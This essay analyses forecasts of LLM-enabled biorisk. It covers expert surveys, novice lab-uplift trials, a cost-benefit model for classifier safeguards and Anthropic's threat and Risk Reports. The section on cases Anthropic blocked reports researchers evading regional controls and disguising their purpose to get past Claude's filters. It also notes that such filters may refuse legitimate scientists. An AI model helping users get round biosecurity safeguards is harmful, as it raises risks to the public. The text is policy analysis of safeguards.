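Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Assuming other capabilities instead changed the median by a similar amount in several cases.

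OpenAI's o3 had already met that condition. Williams and colleagues tested it with SecureBio and found that by April 2025 it matched the best of five teams of virologists. Most of the people surveyed hadn't expected a model to do this until after 2030.

The risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5 percent. Forecasters who thought the result was years away may have imagined a world in which AI was also much better at practical laboratory help. The early result partly showed that the test was easier for AI than they had supposed. When the experts assumed that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which is far more alarming than a test score, their median was 1.25 percent, no higher than for the test score. They seem to have treated good test answers as a sign of practical help on a similar scale.

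The experts were more optimistic about safeguards, which lowered their estimate from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent. The lower estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* assumes that the best models would have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and that major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about 90 percent of the risk that AI added, or 0.85 of 0.95 percentage points. No single company could put all of them in place, so one company's own classifiers would presumably achieve less.

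In a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices in Active Site's laboratory trial would complete all three core tasks. They asked before the trial's results were known, so the forecasts could be checked against the outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
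| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Superforecasters (30 people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Virologists (17) | 30 percent | 40 percent |

The virologists did worst, even though they were the most familiar with the work. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could partly be due to chance.

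The same people also forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The forecast covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models gave a different result. If 25 percent of novices with models succeeded, against 5 percent without, the median outbreak estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of the novices with models succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent. A fivefold increase in the success rate therefore slightly more than doubles the estimated risk. That is plausible, because some of the risk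 comes from accidents and trained people, and improving novices' skills doesn't affect that part. The forecasters didn't expect such a large gain soon. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030.

The two studies show that forecasters expected models to take longer than they did to match experts on virology questions, and overestimated how much those models would help a novice with laboratory work. The 1.5 percent figure was therefore probably too high for the models of mid-2025. Nobody has yet published the laboratory results needed to tell whether it is too high for the models of late 2026.

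### From a test result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) argues for estimating risk directly from test results. Suppose a trial finds that a model enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus. The developer still doesn't know how much more likely an epidemic has become, so it can't compare the cost of a safeguard with its benefit.

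Righetti's model covers one threat: an individual or a group of up to five people causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It expands the factors in an expected loss to six: the number of people with a given level of education and enough money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He then imagines an AI system that passes two tests by raising the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work from 1 to 11 percent and by helping those graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate as satisfactory.

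| | Baseline | With the AI system, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15 percent (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.05 percent (0.15 to 12.75) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges are Righetti's 90 percent intervals. He values the extra 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, using an American government agency's figure of about $8.75 million per life. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is largely because most of the newly capable people lack a biology doctorate, and Righetti thinks people without one are less likely to make an attempt.

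He acknowledges that his estimate of how many people would try is among the weakest parts of the model. For science graduates without a relevant doctorate, he uses 0.03 attempts a year per million people, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. He arrived at this estimate by comparing past cases of terrorists who sought unconventional weapons with other rare kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents, and with expert opinion. The top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, as wide as the gap between the pessimist and the skeptic in the earlier example. But because he states the assumption as a number, people can dispute it, and governments with secret records could improve it.

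Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own figures. Their median estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, somewhat less than Righetti's. They had read his draft and may have anchored on his numbers, which weakens the support their estimates give his. He also drew on the survey by Williams and colleagues, which he helped to write, so his study and the survey aren't independent.

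The model also shows why a laboratory trial, which measures only the chance of laboratory success, could miss much of the danger. If science graduates' chance of success rises to 10 percent and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their rate of attempts rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

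These estimates make it possible to try the procedure of Koessler and colleagues. Suppose a developer arbitrarily decides that its model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the outbreak estimate rose by roughly 0.02 points for each additional percentage point of novices who succeeded, so the trigger would be a rise of five points, for example from 5 to 10 percent. Each point of success adds about 0.09 points of risk by Righetti's figures and about 0.05 by his reviewers' figures, so the trigger would be a rise of one or two points. The studies define success and an epidemic differently, so the comparison is loose, but they would lead to different triggers.

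Testing for any of these triggers would be difficult. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent. Active Site's trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would take thousands. A developer with a fairly strict limit on risk would therefore have to act well before a trial could show that its model had exceeded the limit.

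### The break-even attack rate

A developer can also leave the attempt rate open and ask how high it would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. Let a be the number of attempts a year, s the amount by which the unprotected model raises an attempt's chance of success, D the damage from a success, e the share of the added risk that the safeguard removes, and C its yearly cost. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of a × s × D × e each year. It breaks even when that equals C, so the break-even attack rate is

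a* = C / (s × D × e).

If the developer isn't sure that the model has the capability, it can divide the result by the probability that it does.

The example below uses Righetti's central figures for s and D. In this example, an attempt means a science graduate without a relevant doctorate working on an attack for at least a month.

- The model raises the chance of laboratory success by 10 percentage points, 26 percent of those who succeed would also overcome the other obstacles, and 20 percent of releases would become epidemics. So s is 0.10 × 0.26 × 0.20, or about 0.5 percent.
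- An epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. At $8.75 million per life, D is about $22 trillion.
- Classifiers cost $200 million a year, the invented figure from the earlier examples.

Under these assumptions, the unprotected model adds about $114 billion to the expected loss from each attempt. If the classifiers remove half of this, they save $57 billion per attempt and break even at 0.0035 attempts a year, or one every 280 years.

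The effectiveness of the safeguards is uncertain, so the table gives a range. The 90 percent figure comes from the forecasters' estimate for strong safeguards across the industry plus screening of DNA orders, and is probably too high for one company. The 10 percent figure might apply if most attackers could switch to another model. The last column assumes a much smaller epidemic, with deaths at the bottom of Righetti's range.

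| Share of the added risk that classifiers remove | Break-even rate if an epidemic kills 2.5 million | Break-even rate if it kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | One attempt in 510 years | One in 20 years |
| 50 percent | One in 280 years | One in 11 years |
| 10 percent | One in 57 years | One in 2.3 years |

Righetti's central figures are 20 million science graduates with enough money and 0.03 attempts per million of them a year, which gives about 0.6 attempts a year worldwide. Nearly all of these would fail. At that rate, the classifiers are worth having in every cell of the table. At the bottom of his range, 0.06 attempts a year, they are still worth having if an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. If it would kill 100,000, they must remove at least about 73 percent of the added risk to be worth having. The earlier skeptic, who expected one attempt in a thousand years, would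 reject them in every case. Anyone who takes that position has to defend a specific claim about how rare attempts are or dispute another assumption.

The same method gives a less clear answer about delay. Suppose again that holding the model back for a year costs $8 billion, and that attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Without classifiers, the delay breaks even at 0.07 attempts a year, or one every 14 years. If classifiers already remove 90 percent of the risk, the delay prevents only the remaining tenth and breaks even at 0.7 attempts a year, slightly above the rate that Righetti's figures imply. If the classifiers remove only half, the delay breaks even at 0.14 attempts a year and looks worthwhile. The earlier calculation assumed a loss of $10 billion a year and made a pause hard to justify once classifiers were running. Righetti's figures imply a loss several times larger, so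 the decision depends much more on how well the classifiers work.

### Can anyone forecast an event this rare?

Decades of experience may not show whether these forecasts are right, just as they may not settle the dispute between the pessimist and the skeptic. Even if the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.5 percent, there is a 47 percent chance of getting through 50 years without one. Predictions about test scores and laboratory trials can be checked much sooner, so they are the best available evidence of how far to trust the forecasters.

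The median forecaster expected five times as many novices with models to succeed in the trial as actually did. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial best had a median outbreak estimate of 0.18 percent, close to the group's 0.3 percent, and their median fell to 0.10 percent after they saw the results. So the misjudgment doesn't seem to have distorted the outbreak estimates much. But the similarity could also mean that forecasters based those estimates on a general impression of the danger and gave little thought to laboratory skill.

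A median also hides a lot of disagreement. Before the results, a quarter of the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. Suppose five people give estimates of 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 percent. Their median is 0.3 percent, but their average is about 1.3 percent. Someone who gives all five equal weight should use the average to calculate an expected loss, and the median could understate that loss by a factor of about four. But one careless or confused answer can dominate an average, and Righetti suspects that some people in the survey he used had misread a question. A decision-maker can learn more from the range of answers than from either figure.

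Estimates of damage have a similar problem, because a few enormous epidemics account for much of the average death toll in historical data. In the sources Righetti compares, most averages fall between 1 and 4.5 million deaths, but the range drops to 0.4 to 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people. A break-even rate based on the average is therefore sensitive to events for which there is hardly any evidence.

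Attackers also adapt to safeguards. If one model refuses, a person may try another, hide the purpose of a question or choose a different weapon. Estimates for natural disasters don't face this difficulty, because floods don't adapt to levees. In the break-even formula, a safeguard's effectiveness may fall as attackers learn to get around it, and the number of attempts may rise if word spreads that AI makes success more likely. Righetti allows for more attempts by doubling his attempt rate for science graduates in the scenario with AI, but he has no data to calculate the size of the increase. He also notes that terrorism tends to come in waves, so a long-term average can be a poor guide to the next few years.

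These are good reasons not to let an estimate of 0.9 or 1.1 percent decide whether a company releases a model, but much weaker reasons to avoid estimates when writing a trigger. A developer has to do the calculation to learn that cheap classifiers are still justified if some of the numbers are wrong by a factor of a hundred, while the case for a long delay can reverse if one number changes by a factor of two.

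### The cases Anthropic blocked

Records of actual attempts would improve these estimates more than another survey would. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) seems at first to supply some, because it describes misuse that the company disrupted in seven areas, including biology, between December 2025 and August 2026.

The biology cases involved working scientists. In May, for example, a researcher asked Claude to help write a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the proposed research concerned changes to how the virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic blocked the request, saying such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments but also make the virus more dangerous.

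Anthropic didn't know what the researchers intended, which was part of the reason it withheld their names, institutions and countries, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The researchers had evaded controls that keep users in certain regions from reaching Claude, and had tried to disguise the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned their accounts. Their secrecy is suspicious, but any scientist in a blocked region has to evade those controls to use Claude, and a scientist with legitimate questions may disguise them if a filter keeps refusing them. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes Anthropic's warning that harmful and beneficial biology are often difficult to distinguish.

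Some press coverage dropped this uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons", whereas Anthropic had described research that could have led to such weapons. Furedi criticizes this kind of shift from "could" to "will".

The cases can't supply an attempt rate, because Anthropic selected its most notable and novel findings instead of counting every case, and because they leave out people whom it failed to detect or who used other companies' models. The report is good evidence that some trained people seek help with dangerous research while hiding what they are doing, and that monitoring catches some of them. The people in these cases also differ from the novices whom the lower biological triggers are meant to stop.

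Even if Anthropic had detected every attempt to use Claude for a biological weapon and had found none in eight months, the true rate could still be as high as four or five a year, by the usual statistical rule. The break-even rates for classifiers range from one attempt in 510 years to one in about two years, so eight months without an attempt couldn't show that attempts were rare enough to do without classifiers. A single confirmed attempt would be much more informative, but to confirm one, investigators would have to establish intent, probably with help from police or intelligence agencies.

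Anthropic said in the report that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, had been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer give the same assurance about its current models, so it has restricted a wider range of biology questions on its newer ones. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

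### Risk Reports

Anthropic's current policy shifts partly from thresholds to an overall judgment of risk. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, including biological weapons, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether, and why, the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. Under the original if-then commitments, a developer had to show only that it had the required safeguards in place.

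Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has reached a trigger, or which safeguards will then be enough. Its earlier policies prescribed a fixed level of safeguards, so it now asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would like outside bodies to judge the arguments.

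Risk Reports also address marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks that AI companies together are imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee the company), as well as from the chief executive. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. This partly addresses a problem raised by Koessler and colleagues, which is that if each developer treats its competitors' expected recklessness as part of the background risk, all of them can justify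 being reckless.

A Risk Report could include the attempt rate, and Anthropic could revise its estimate every few months as evidence about attackers changes. But the policy doesn't require a probability, an attempt rate or an estimate of how much risk the safeguards remove, and it doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. Anthropic decides whether the benefits are large enough when it already knows the risks and has a model to sell. A limit set in advance is meant to avoid that situation. Anthropic could reduce this problem without promising to pause, by publishing a break-even attack rate for each major safeguard, and the assumptions behind it, before the next model is ready. If the company later decided that a safeguard was no longer worth keeping, outsiders could then see which assumptions had changed.
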